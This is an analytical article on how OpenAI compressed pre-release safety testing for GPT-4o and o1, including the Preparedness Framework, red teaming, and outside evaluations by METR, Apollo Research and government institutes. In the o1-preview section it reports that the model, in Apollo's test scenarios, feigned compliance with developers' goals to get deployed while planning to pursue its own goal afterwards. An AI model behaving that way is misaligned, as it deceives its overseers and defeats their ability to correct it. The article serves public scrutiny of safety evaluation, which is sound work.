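# Shortened pre-release safety testing of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3

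## What OpenAI had promised to test before a release, 2022 to early 2024

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, tests its AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour before releasing them. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, in a story also run by the Sun Journal, that testers had compressed the catastrophic-risk tests of a model called GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI, which used to allow months for safety testing, now gave testers days. The newer models included o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering.

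OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o. In both cases, the safety staff's power to move a launch date, change what the company launched, or get more time for testing depended partly on what OpenAI had already promised. By early 2024, it had promised a lot about what it would test but almost nothing about how long the testing would take.

### Kinds of pre-release test

The test that takes the least effort is an automated question set. Staff write prompts meant to draw out forbidden answers, such as hate speech or advice on self-harm, then use software classifiers and human reviewers to count how often the model gives them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes sets like these, which the company built for GPT-4, its main model of 2023, to quickly compare checkpoints, the versions of a model saved at different stages of training. A system card is the document OpenAI publishes on a model's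 safety tests and their results.

Question sets only reveal problems their writers thought to ask about. Red teamers can find others by trying by hand to make the model produce harmful output and following up on whatever looks promising. OpenAI's staff do some of this work, and the company hires outside specialists for subjects such as chemistry or nuclear risk.

Neither method shows whether a dangerous answer would help anyone. To test that, testers run trials in which one group of people attempts a task with a search engine and another attempts it with a search engine and the model. If both groups do equally well, the model has added little. GPT-4's red teamers did a rough version of this when they put the same weapons-related questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours.

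A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. So testers also examine fine-tuned versions, which the developer has trained further on a narrow set of examples, to find out what a determined misuser could get from the model if it did not refuse. This is part of a broader effort called elicitation, which tries to draw out the most a model can do so that tests do not understate its abilities.

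Finally, outside organisations run their own evaluations. For GPT-4, the outside evaluator was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became the separate organisation METR. The developer decides what an outside evaluator can see and when its access begins.

A shorter schedule hurts some of these tests more than others. A question set runs about as fast as the computers allow, but a human trial needs participants and graders, fine-tuning needs data and a training run, and outside testers need time to learn how to get good results from an unfamiliar model.

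### GPT-4's six months

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. The company wrote in the system card that it had spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before the launch. Critics later used this figure as a benchmark for later releases. When the Financial Times reported on o3 in 2025, it noted for comparison that GPT-4's testers had had up to six months. Windows Central, citing that reporting, wrote that GPT-4's tests had turned up dangerous capabilities two months in.

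OpenAI spent the six months on testing, safety training and ordinary product improvement. From August it recruited outside experts, eventually more than 50, in fields ranging from biological risk and cybersecurity to law and education. It gave them early versions of GPT-4 with minimal safeguards, and later versions with safeguards still in development. Staff used the experts' findings to decide which automated tests to build, and retrained the model to refuse harmful requests more often. By launch, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer requests for disallowed content. Fortune (2023) reported that Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, said the company had spent the six months fine-tuning the model to be safer and easier to use.

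OpenAI also worried that a launch would speed up the race between AI developers and lower safety standards across the industry, so it hired forecasters to estimate the effect. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the racing. OpenAI launched in March.

More than a dozen of the red teamers described the work to the Financial Times for Murgia's *OpenAI's red team* (2023), and many thought the assessment was rigorous. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who looked at cyberattacks on military systems, was surprised by how detailed the early model's answers were, but she and other security testers found them considerably safer as the months went by. A long testing window lets testers report a problem, wait for the fix and try again. Others were less satisfied, including Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who wanted much more robust evaluations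 before anyone connected such models to the internet.

Murgia found that the experts each spent only 10 to 40 hours on the testing, spread over several months. For 50 people, that comes to between 500 and 2,000 hours in total, or at most about one person's working year.

Nathan Labenz, a software entrepreneur on the red team, worked 80 hours a week for two months, far outside that range. His account, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, is the most critical from inside the exercise. He counted about 30 participants, half of them engaged, and said the company gave them little guidance. Late in the project OpenAI supplied a version that it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but that version failed one of his most basic tests. He asked whether GPT-4 had to meet any set conditions before release, and OpenAI would not tell him. After he took his worries to a board member, OpenAI removed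 him from the programme. He nonetheless supported the launch, and he softened his criticism further in a later interview with Rob Wiblin, *Nathan Labenz on the final push for AGI*, where he said there had been "a lot more going on than I saw". His complaint about guidance still matters for the yardstick, because six months of access are less useful to people who do not know how to get the most out of the model.

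ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire money and computing power without human help, and found that the versions it tested were ineffective at this. But OpenAI had not let ARC fine-tune the model, and ARC did not have access to the version that was released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI conceded in the system card that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and be able to fine-tune it. ARC called its testing so far "insufficient for many reasons", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up*. OpenAI's staff ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before release, though they had tested several similar versions in the weeks before.

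The six months run from the end of GPT-4's main training to its release. The figure is a fair measure of how long outsiders could probe a model and see their findings acted on, but GPT-4 kept changing during that time, so nobody had six months to test the exact version that the public got.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

Three weeks after GPT-4's launch, OpenAI turned its practice with that model into something like a general policy. It wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that it conducts "rigorous testing" before releasing any new system, and that making later systems safe might sometimes take longer than the six months spent on GPT-4. It also asked for effective governance at a global scale, "so no one cuts corners to get ahead". OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) said the company was "committed to independent auditing of our technologies". None of these statements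 bound OpenAI to a schedule.

A more formal promise followed on 21 July 2023, when the White House announced that seven companies had agreed to a set of voluntary commitments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's summary, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft alongside OpenAI. The text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Its first item commits the companies to internal and external red teaming of their models, drawing on independent experts, for all major public releases within its scope. They were to give significant attention to:

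- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- the effects of connecting a model to tools, including control of physical systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

A separate item commits them to publish a report on each significant new release, including the safety evaluations they conducted.

The pledge had two weaknesses as a constraint on OpenAI. First, it was voluntary, with no penalty and no inspector, and the companies intended it to last only until regulation on the same issues came into force. Second, it applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 named as part of that frontier. Read strictly, it did not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4, a limit noted by analysts at the Washington think tank CNAS (2023). Even so, when the Post asked about GPT-4o in 2024,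 OpenAI's spokesperson presented the company's tests as compliance with the pledge, according to the Sun Journal.

On time, the document is silent. A company could honour every word of the testing commitment in a month, or in a few days.

### The Preparedness Framework of December 2023

OpenAI made its most detailed promise on 18 December 2023 in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a 27-page set of rules for testing models for catastrophic risk. The company defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or kill or severely harm many people. "We really need to have science," Aleksander Madry, the head of the new Preparedness team, told Axios (*OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023).

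Under the framework, OpenAI rates a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories. It may release the model only if no rating is above medium.

| Category | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for instance by more than halving the time needed | Finds and exploits valuable flaws in well-defended systems without human help, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan |
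| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Gives existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a new kind of threat, or lets anyone with basic training create one |
| Persuasion | Writes content as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Persuades as effectively as someone able to change opinion across a whole country |
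| Model autonomy | Chains many kinds of action together and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks on a small project | Does open-ended, novel AI research work that would be a significant step towards improving itself |

The document's critical level includes models that can survive and replicate on their own or do AI research without people. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to revise them. It also promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers outside the four categories.

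The procedure starts with the Preparedness team measuring each model's risk without safeguards. The team tests the base model with specially written prompts, along with versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question, so that the result reflects the worst case it knows of. It then runs the same evaluations on the model with safeguards in place. Both results go on a scorecard, with a level for each category. The only scorecard in the document is a mock-up, which describes tests such as a comparison of biologists working with and without GPT but has "X%" in place of results.

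OpenAI may release a model only if it scores medium or below after safeguards in every category, and may develop it further only if it scores high or below. OpenAI counted restricting a model to trusted users as a possible safeguard, which makes the release rule looser. A high score before safeguards also requires the company to tighten security against theft of the model.

The results and the team's recommendations go to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from across the company. The group weighs the evidence, and its chair sends the case to OpenAI's leadership with a draft of possible next steps. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The board of directors automatically receives the paperwork and may reverse that decision.

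The group can therefore only advise. Leadership appoints its members and chair after consulting the board. OpenAI instructed the group to recommend measures that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", with a pause in release or development as a last resort. Leadership can also decide without the group, which under the document "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Even changes to the scorecard need leadership's approval. The surest leverage safety staff had under these rules was a test result bad enough to rate a model high risk, and they needed enough time to test properly to get one.

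OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no minimum period for testing a model before release, for the Safety Advisory Group to study the results, or for the independent auditors OpenAI promised to bring in. It does require monthly reports from the Preparedness team, new evaluations whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubles, and safety drills at least once a year. It also has a fast track for bringing urgent risks to the Safety Advisory Group. The group sets how often audits happen, and leadership or the board can request one. Release depends on a model's risk score, but a model can score medium either because it is safe or because testers ran out of time to draw out what it can do. The closest the framework comes to a standard for testers' effort is a note on the mock-up scorecard that they should use the "best known capability elicitation techniques".

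In an early review, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the AI policy blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad the document existed and thought it better than expected, but he found it very vague in places and warned that it relied on the company "honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics". OpenAI had no board committee with the power to delay a release until later in 2024, and it rewrote the framework in April 2025.

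OpenAI released GPT-4 nine months before these rules existed, so its long testing period doesn't show how the rules would work under a deadline. GPT-4o was the first big model to go through the new tests, and OpenAI launched it in May 2024 after one week of them.

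## GPT-4o: one week of catastrophic-risk tests before the May 2024 launch

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 in a live webcast hosted by its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. The "o" stands for "omni". The model takes in text, sound, images and video, and can reply in text, speech or pictures. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports that it matched GPT-4 Turbo, which the company already sold, on English text and code. It was also much faster and half the price, and could answer a spoken question in about a third of a second.

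In July the Washington Post reported on the weeks before that webcast, in a story the Sun Journal carried in full. The Post spoke to three people familiar with the matter, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. It also spoke to OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held and an unnamed representative of the company's Preparedness team. Nearly all the detail about how the team got ready comes from that representative, so the sequence of events is largely OpenAI's own account.

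### From April to the launch

In April the representative realised the team would have little time to test GPT-4o before the launch. He spoke to company leaders, including Murati, and they agreed on a "fallback plan". If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o the team had already tested.

A few weeks before the launch, the team started "dry runs" of the tests. The representative told the Post that the aim was to have "all systems go the moment we have the model". Staff booked human evaluators in several cities to stand ready, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

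Before testing began, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices. Testers then ran the catastrophic-risk evaluations in one week, and OpenAI launched the model on schedule.

The fallback plan is the best evidence that safety staff had some leverage over this launch. Leaders could act on a bad result without cancelling the event, which made it easier for them to listen. But the staff only gained a say in which version OpenAI launched, and the date stayed the same. The plan, as the representative described it, also dealt only with an alarming result. He did not tell the Post what OpenAI would launch if the week ended before the testers had finished.

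One of the Post's sources complained that leaders had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". But OpenAI had a tested version in reserve, so it could expect to launch something that day whatever the tests found. The invitation is therefore good evidence that leaders had fixed the date, but weaker evidence that they had decided to ignore the results.

### What the three sources alleged

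The sources alleged that some members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through a new testing protocol to meet a date OpenAI's leaders had chosen. Employees complained about the compressed schedule, but the company went ahead with it. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three sources told the Post, according to the text published in the Sun Journal.

None of them alleged, in the published story, that GPT-4o had failed a test, that anyone had hidden a result, or that the model was dangerous. Employees had expected it to pass, which was reasonable because its English text and code were about as good as GPT-4 Turbo's. Many of them were dismayed to see the company treat its new protocol as an afterthought.

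The complaint still has some force. GPT-4o was an easy first case for the Preparedness Framework because little was at stake in the test results. If leaders would not delay even that launch for testing, staff had reason to wonder what would happen with a model that might fail the tests.

The Post also cited complaints from former employees, which are consistent with what the three sources said but do not confirm it. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", a criticism of the company as a whole. William Saunders, a former research engineer, said in a podcast that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He had resigned in February, so he cannot have been describing the final week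 before GPT-4o's launch.

Outsiders also could not check the account. In June, several current and former OpenAI employees had signed an open letter asking AI companies to exempt workers from confidentiality agreements so they could warn regulators and the public about risks. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told the Post that the public has "no meaningful assurances" that companies follow their own safety policies.

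### OpenAI's two replies

Held told the Post that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said the company had carried out "extensive internal and external" tests to meet its White House commitments, and had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. She added that it had committed to allocating more time to the process in future.

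The Preparedness representative confirmed that the evaluations had taken place in one week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but the timing had been "squeezed". He did not think the team had "skirted on" the tests, and he said the team had the full support of top executives. Afterwards, he said, the team's reaction was "Let's not do it again." He told the Post that the team was "rethinking our whole way of doing it" because this was "just not the best way to do it".

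Both replies say that the testing was adequate and that OpenAI should allow more time in future. In the Sun Journal's account, neither disputes that the tests took a week or that the launch date came first. Held defended all of OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o, including work on features it had not yet released. Only the representative directly addressed the catastrophic-risk tests, the part the sources had complained about.

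His criticism of the schedule deserves more weight than her denial, since he was speaking for the company and had no obvious reason to make the process sound worse than it was. His claim that a week was sufficient is harder to assess, because the framework set no minimum and OpenAI decided for itself when the tests were complete.

### What OpenAI tested outside that week

OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, almost three months after the launch and weeks after the Post's story. At launch, the company had said publicly only that GPT-4o did not score above medium risk in any of the framework's categories. According to the card's fuller account, the testing of GPT-4o lasted much longer than a week.

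More than 100 outside red teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, tried to make the model misbehave between early March and late June 2024. OpenAI ran this in four phases:

- Ten people tried early checkpoints that were still in development, one exchange at a time.
- Thirty people tried checkpoints with early safeguards, and could now hold longer conversations and show the model images.
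- Sixty-five people tried later checkpoints and candidates for release, with improved safeguards.
- Sixty-five people tried the final candidates in live spoken conversation, through the iPhone app.

About ten weeks of the exercise came before the launch and about six weeks after it. OpenAI gave dates only for the whole exercise, so it is unclear which phases had ended by 13 May.

The red teamers mostly looked for dangers outside the framework, including erotic and violent content, misinformation, bias, privacy breaches, impersonation and copyright. They focused particularly on risks from the model's ability to listen and speak. Some were scientists who explored what the model could do in their fields. But their ten weeks of work could not replace the tests for hacking ability or help with biological weapons, which the team had only one week to run.

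The longer testing schedule helped with speech. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May with text output only and kept testing its voice. In rare cases, the model started imitating the voice of the person talking to it without being asked. In one recording, it exclaims "No!" and then continues in a voice like the red teamer's. OpenAI restricted the model to a few preset voices and built a separate classifier to stop its speech if it deviated from them. In the company's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation.

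Other safeguards improved between an early version and the one OpenAI deployed. The model correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice 98% of the time, up from 83%. It was also supposed to hedge about a speaker's accent and refuse to guess their intelligence, and its accuracy on questions about such sensitive traits rose from 60% to 84%. In August, background noise, echoes and interruptions still seemed to make the safeguards less reliable, and OpenAI was working on fixes.

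OpenAI delayed GPT-4o's voice features until the autumn while safety tests continued, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. By releasing the rest of GPT-4o first, the company could launch on 13 May and still allow more time for safety work on the voice features.

Outside evaluators of catastrophic risk had no such influence, because they became involved after the text version was public. METR, the successor to ARC's evaluation team, gave GPT-4o 77 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general research. The easiest would take a skilled person a few minutes, and one of the hardest, training a program to classify recordings of monkeys, almost 16 hours. METR compared the model's results with those of people working under different time limits.

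Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, tested GPT-4o for the abilities a model would need for scheming, or secretly working against its developers' intentions. In question-and-answer tests, GPT-4o reasoned well about what other people believed. It did much worse when it had to use this reasoning while carrying out a task, and Apollo concluded that it was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. If the findings had been alarming, OpenAI would have had to withdraw or restrict a model that people were already using.

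### The Preparedness scores

OpenAI wrote that it had run its Preparedness evaluations throughout the model's development, "including a final sweep before model launch". This sweep was very probably the week of testing that the Post described.

| Category | Main tests | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 172 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each | Solved 19% at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level | Low |
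| Biological threats | Experts and novices answered questions about making a biological threat, with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse | Not enough help to reach the medium threshold | Low |
| Persuasion | Articles and chatbots on political topics against articles by professional writers; speech against human speech | Text no more persuasive overall, but ahead in 3 of 12 comparisons; speech less persuasive than a person's | Medium, marginally |
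| Model autonomy | Tasks a model would need to do to copy itself and acquire resources | No complete success in 100 trials | Low |

The Safety Advisory Group recommended these ratings. A model's overall rating is its highest in any category, so GPT-4o was rated medium overall, the maximum allowed for release.

GPT-4o was far from capable of serious damage in cybersecurity or autonomy, which makes the single week of testing less worrying than it sounds. If earlier checkpoints were just as weak, testers only had to confirm in the final tests that the last stretch of training had not changed much, and a week may well have been enough.

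The scores may not reflect the most the model could do. OpenAI wrote that it had tried several methods to draw out GPT-4o's abilities, including custom training, but many of the failures it described were clumsy. In the hacking exercises, the model sometimes printed a file so large that it filled its working memory. In the autonomy tasks, it completed many of the individual steps but lost a lot of time to simple coding mistakes. Testers can sometimes fix such faults with a better scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and act in many steps. Building one takes trial and error, which a team with only a week has little time for.

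It is also unclear how much of the August scorecard existed in May. For the speech part of the persuasion tests, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in American states without a competitive Senate race, then surveyed participants again a week later to see whether the effect had lasted. Such a study could hardly fit inside one week, so OpenAI must have begun it before the final sweep or finished it after the launch, when speech was still unreleased. The card doesn't date the study. The ratings OpenAI published in August may therefore rest partly on work that its leaders did not have on 13 May.

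### The Wall Street Journal and Fortune accounts

The Wall Street Journal revisited the launch on 27 September 2024 in a long article about turmoil at OpenAI. Slashdot's short summary, published under the Journal's headline, *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024), mentions employees' reports of rushed launches and inadequate safety testing. According to Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024), the Journal reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite concerns that the model had not been tested enough and was too risky to deploy.

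Fortune published a fuller version on 1 October. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* that teams had only nine days for safety assessments and worked days of 20 hours or more to finish by the launch. They attributed both details to one anonymous person familiar with the rollout, who said, "It was definitely rushed." The reporters noted that the Journal had already published aspects of this timeline and that several sources had independently confirmed them to Fortune, but did not specify which aspects.

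The same person said that safety teams had pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier releases for them, over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she told the safety teams that the date could not change. Fortune's sources said this was because OpenAI wanted to take attention away from Google, which was about to present new AI features at its I/O developer conference on 14 May. OpenAI scheduled its own event for the day before.

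Much of this fits the Post's story. Fortune's nine days is close to the Post's "a single week", and the two figures may cover slightly different work, since Fortune's is for safety assessments in general and the Post's is for the catastrophic-risk tests. Murati's refusal also fits the fallback plan. According to the two accounts combined, she agreed in April to a possible change of version and later refused to change the date.

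The accounts conflict over whether the testers finished. OpenAI's representative told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests. Kahn and colleagues reported in Fortune that the safety testing "was not entirely concluded or verified" by the launch, though the team's preliminary view was that GPT-4o was safe. Both accounts could be nearly true if the testers had run every test but had not yet checked all the results. The representative had described no rule for what OpenAI would do if the launch date arrived before the tests were finished. If Fortune's account is right, that happened, and OpenAI launched the model.

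OpenAI rejected Fortune's account. It said that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model, and that it had "followed a deliberate and empirical safety process" for GPT-4o. The claim about timing is hard to reconcile with what its representative had told the Post in July. He had seen in April that time for the tests would be tight, so he arranged a fallback, dry runs and standby evaluators, which would not have been necessary if the team's readiness had set the date. The reason for choosing 13 May is less certain, because the Google explanation comes from anonymous sources and later became a subject of lawsuits against OpenAI.

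### The dispute over persuasion

According to Fortune's source, a safety researcher found after the launch that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, and told colleagues that the model might be high risk in that category. A high rating would have barred the model's release unless safeguards lowered the rating.

OpenAI told Kahn and colleagues that the higher ratings came from a methodological flaw in the later tests and did not reflect the model's real risk. In a statement to Axios, it said GPT-4o "did not reach high risk levels" and that hundreds of millions of people had used it safely since May.

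The persuasion studies in the system card mostly support OpenAI. GPT-4o's text was no more persuasive overall than professional writers' articles. Its recorded speech shifted opinions 78% as much as a human recording did, and its live conversations 65% as much as a conversation with a person. Those results fall far short of the framework's description of high risk. Safe use is weaker evidence, since a model could slightly shift many people's opinions without anyone noticing.

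However, Fortune's article does not explain what the flaw was, and the system card reports no persuasion score above medium, so outsiders cannot judge the disputed result. Persuasion may also have been poorly suited to testing before release. OpenAI dropped it from the framework in April 2025, and an AI safety researcher outside the company told Fortune (2025) that the risk is difficult to evaluate before deployment.

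If the OpenAI researcher was right, the tests before launch missed a result that should have held GPT-4o back. The company's account implies that a persuasion test could be wrong by a whole risk level, and that staff would have needed time before the launch to recheck the work and find the error. An apparent high rating in early May would have gone to the Safety Advisory Group while the earlier version was still available as a fallback, but the researcher raised the result after GPT-4o was already on the market.

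## Whether OpenAI gave testers more time after GPT-4o, May 2024 to February 2025

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike resigned within days of the GPT-4o launch. They had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to prevent existential risks from far more advanced AI. Sutskever's exit is weak evidence about GPT-4o's week of testing because, according to the Sun Journal, he had been absent since the previous November, when he voted to remove chief executive Sam Altman and then quickly recanted. OpenAI later moved the team's work to other parts of the company.

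Leike gave his reasons in posts on X. He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research. His remark that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" fits the complaints about GPT-4o, but he did not run the Preparedness tests and did not say they were too short. William Saunders complained more directly that safety work was rushed to meet shipping dates. He had left before the launch, so if he was right, the rushing began before GPT-4o.

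In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter on the "right to warn" about advanced AI. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous channel to the board and regulators, and not to punish staff who go public when other channels fail. The letter was about speech, but a safety team that is refused another week of testing has more leverage if its members can tell someone outside the company.

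Five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman in July after the Washington Post's story. They asked, among other things, whether OpenAI would keep its promise to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety research, and whether it would let government agencies test its next major model before release. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI was dedicated to rigorous safety protocols at every stage. Altman said the company was working with the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to give it early access to the next model, but he did not say how long the institute would have to test it.

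### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI had already committed to allocating more time for the process in future, according to the Post's paraphrase of company spokesperson Lindsey Held. She did not give a number of days or say who would get the extra time.

The Post reported Held's promise just after describing the Preparedness team's warning to the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study GPT-4o's results, so OpenAI seems to have meant its own staff and advisers. Outside evaluators such as METR might benefit too, but Held did not mention them. Their time is much easier to check, because the system cards sometimes give their dates of access.

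### o1-preview, September 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, two months after the Post's story. It was an early version of o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering.

METR had tested GPT-4o only after its release, but it got earlier access to the o1 models. According to the system card (OpenAI, 2024), METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, a smaller model called o1-mini on 28 August, and the final o1-preview on 3 September. METR stopped work on 9 September, so it had seven days with the final o1-preview and about two weeks with the series.

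METR gave the models multi-step tasks in a virtual computer. It began with a simple scaffold, with which o1-preview scored well below GPT-4o. o1-preview struggled to use the tools and to respond properly when a command produced an unexpected result.

The low score did not fit what METR's testers saw when they read o1-preview's output. The model seemed better than public models at writing code in one go, making sensible plans and suggesting corrections. So METR changed the scaffold to suit those strengths. In one version, the o1 models advised other models that did the work. METR also had the scaffold generate several options at each step and choose among them.

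After a few days of this work, o1-preview performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model on METR's tasks. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, which suggests that METR had fixed a mismatch between o1-preview and the original software rather than improved the software for all models.

The model itself did not improve during that time. If METR had stopped after its first attempt, it would have reported that OpenAI's new reasoning model, o1-preview, was a worse agent than GPT-4o. METR judged that only a small proportion of the remaining failures reflected fundamental limits of the model, and that more computing time per task or a little fine-tuning would raise the score again. It therefore could not put a confident upper bound on what o1-preview could do. After the release, scaffolds such as AIDE substantially improved the model's coding.

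This is a general problem with testing for dangerous abilities. Although a success proves that a model can do a task, a failure may only mean that the testers haven't yet found the right way to ask, and a release decision depends on the failures. Without a version fine-tuned to show more of what the model can do, evaluators need time to try different approaches, and the public will have far more time to do so after release.

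The early underestimate probably did no harm, since even the improved agent only matched a model that was already public. METR also tested the adapted agent on seven hard AI research tasks. It made real progress on two, somewhat less than the best public model made. Slow access to o1-preview made that comparison imprecise.

### Other tests of o1-preview

Red teamers had access to versions of the o1 models for at most six weeks before the launch, from early August to mid-September, compared with about ten weeks for GPT-4o. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI because GPT-4o's red teamers also had to test speech, but by this measure testers had less time after the promise than before it.

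Apollo Research tested the models for scheming again and found more cause for concern than in GPT-4o. In some artificial scenarios, Apollo told o1-preview to pursue a goal, and the model then found that its developers wanted something else. It sometimes chose the developers' preferred option during testing so that they would deploy it, and wrote in its reasoning that it could pursue its own goal afterwards. Apollo believed that the model could not scheme well enough to cause a catastrophe, but said its tests were not designed to rule out such scheming definitively. It had used basic agents and put only modest effort into drawing out the models' abilities, so METR's experience with the scaffold is a reason to treat Apollo's scores as minimums too.

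The model kept changing while OpenAI's own staff tested it. They ran most of the Preparedness tests on a near-final version of o1-preview. Given 12 attempts at each hacking exercise, that version solved 26.7% of the high-school problems and 2.5% of the professional ones, while the final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. Neither version solved any college-level problems.

OpenAI published both sets of results and kept the cybersecurity rating at low, which seems reasonable for a model that failed more than nine in ten professional problems. But the model's success rate on those problems nearly tripled between a version OpenAI described as near-final and the one it was about to release. A change of that size could alter the rating of a model closer to a threshold.

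OpenAI's models were also getting closer to the thresholds. The Safety Advisory Group rated o1-preview medium risk for biological threats, up from low for GPT-4o, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. Fortune also reported grumbling among staff that OpenAI had released o1 prematurely, in the same October 2024 article that described GPT-4o's nine days of safety assessments. Days after o1-preview's launch, OpenAI announced that its board's Safety and Security Committee would have the power to delay releases.

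### The o1 checkpoint dispute, December 2024

OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024 with an updated system card. Readers soon noticed that o1 seemed to do worse than o1-preview on many of OpenAI's own tests.

OpenAI had not run some of the tests on the version of o1 it released, as Transformer (2024), a newsletter on AI policy, reported that week. An OpenAI employee who posts on X as roon said the Preparedness results came from an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview in every meaningful way. He wasn't sure why OpenAI had not communicated this better. He added that progress was so rapid that the company had to write more of these cards, and that the Preparedness tests were meant to certify that models were not dangerous, rather than to show off their abilities.

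Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, found this worse than the original puzzle. He argued that testing a substantially weaker version of a model can't certify the model as safe, and called the hacking score "a completely obsolete result that tells us nothing". He asked OpenAI which results applied to the released o1 and which to o1 pro, a stronger version sold with a $200 monthly subscription. Two days later he had received no substantive answer.

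An earlier checkpoint that fell far short of a threshold gives some reassurance about a later one if the later training changed little, so it is too strong to call tests of the earlier one uninformative. OpenAI had published enough for readers to see how much had changed for o1-preview, but not for o1, and roon's defence was that the released model was much better. OpenAI may have run further tests on the final version and shown them to the Safety Advisory Group. If it did, saying so would have been the simplest answer to Mowshowitz. He would have been surprised if o1 had really belonged at high risk, but not if it deserved a medium rating in more categories than OpenAI gave it.

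METR also tested an earlier checkpoint of o1, though Mowshowitz assumed it had tested the released model. With a tailored scaffold, o1 performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task, but again METR did not consider this a good upper bound on the model's capabilities. It judged about 70% of o1's failures to be probably spurious, for instance because the model used its tools incorrectly, and METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. METR defined "spurious" broadly. With previous models, it had found that a small amount of effort could fix about half of such failures. If the same was true of o1, a little more work would have fixed roughly a third of all its failures.

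METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists the group's o1 report under 31 January 2025, eight weeks after the model's release. The system card had included only a summary.

Government testers had similar trouble with o1. The US AI Safety Institute, which was part of the federal agency NIST, and its British counterpart tested the model together before the launch and gave OpenAI their findings, so the company did provide the kind of access the senators had asked about. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, they had a "limited period" of access, and their version had faults in how it called tools and formatted output. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors.

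Their results point in different directions:

| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models, as a share of the best human improvement | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks | 50% | 67% |

Some of the smaller differences may be within the margin of error. The American hacking test included three cryptography problems that no comparison model had solved. The institutes warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher, and they made no claims about other versions of o1. They called the findings preliminary and said that more time and resources could have broadened them. Having two governments examine a model before its release was a real gain for outside testing, but the version they examined was not well suited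 to using tools, and NIST did not say how long the testing lasted.

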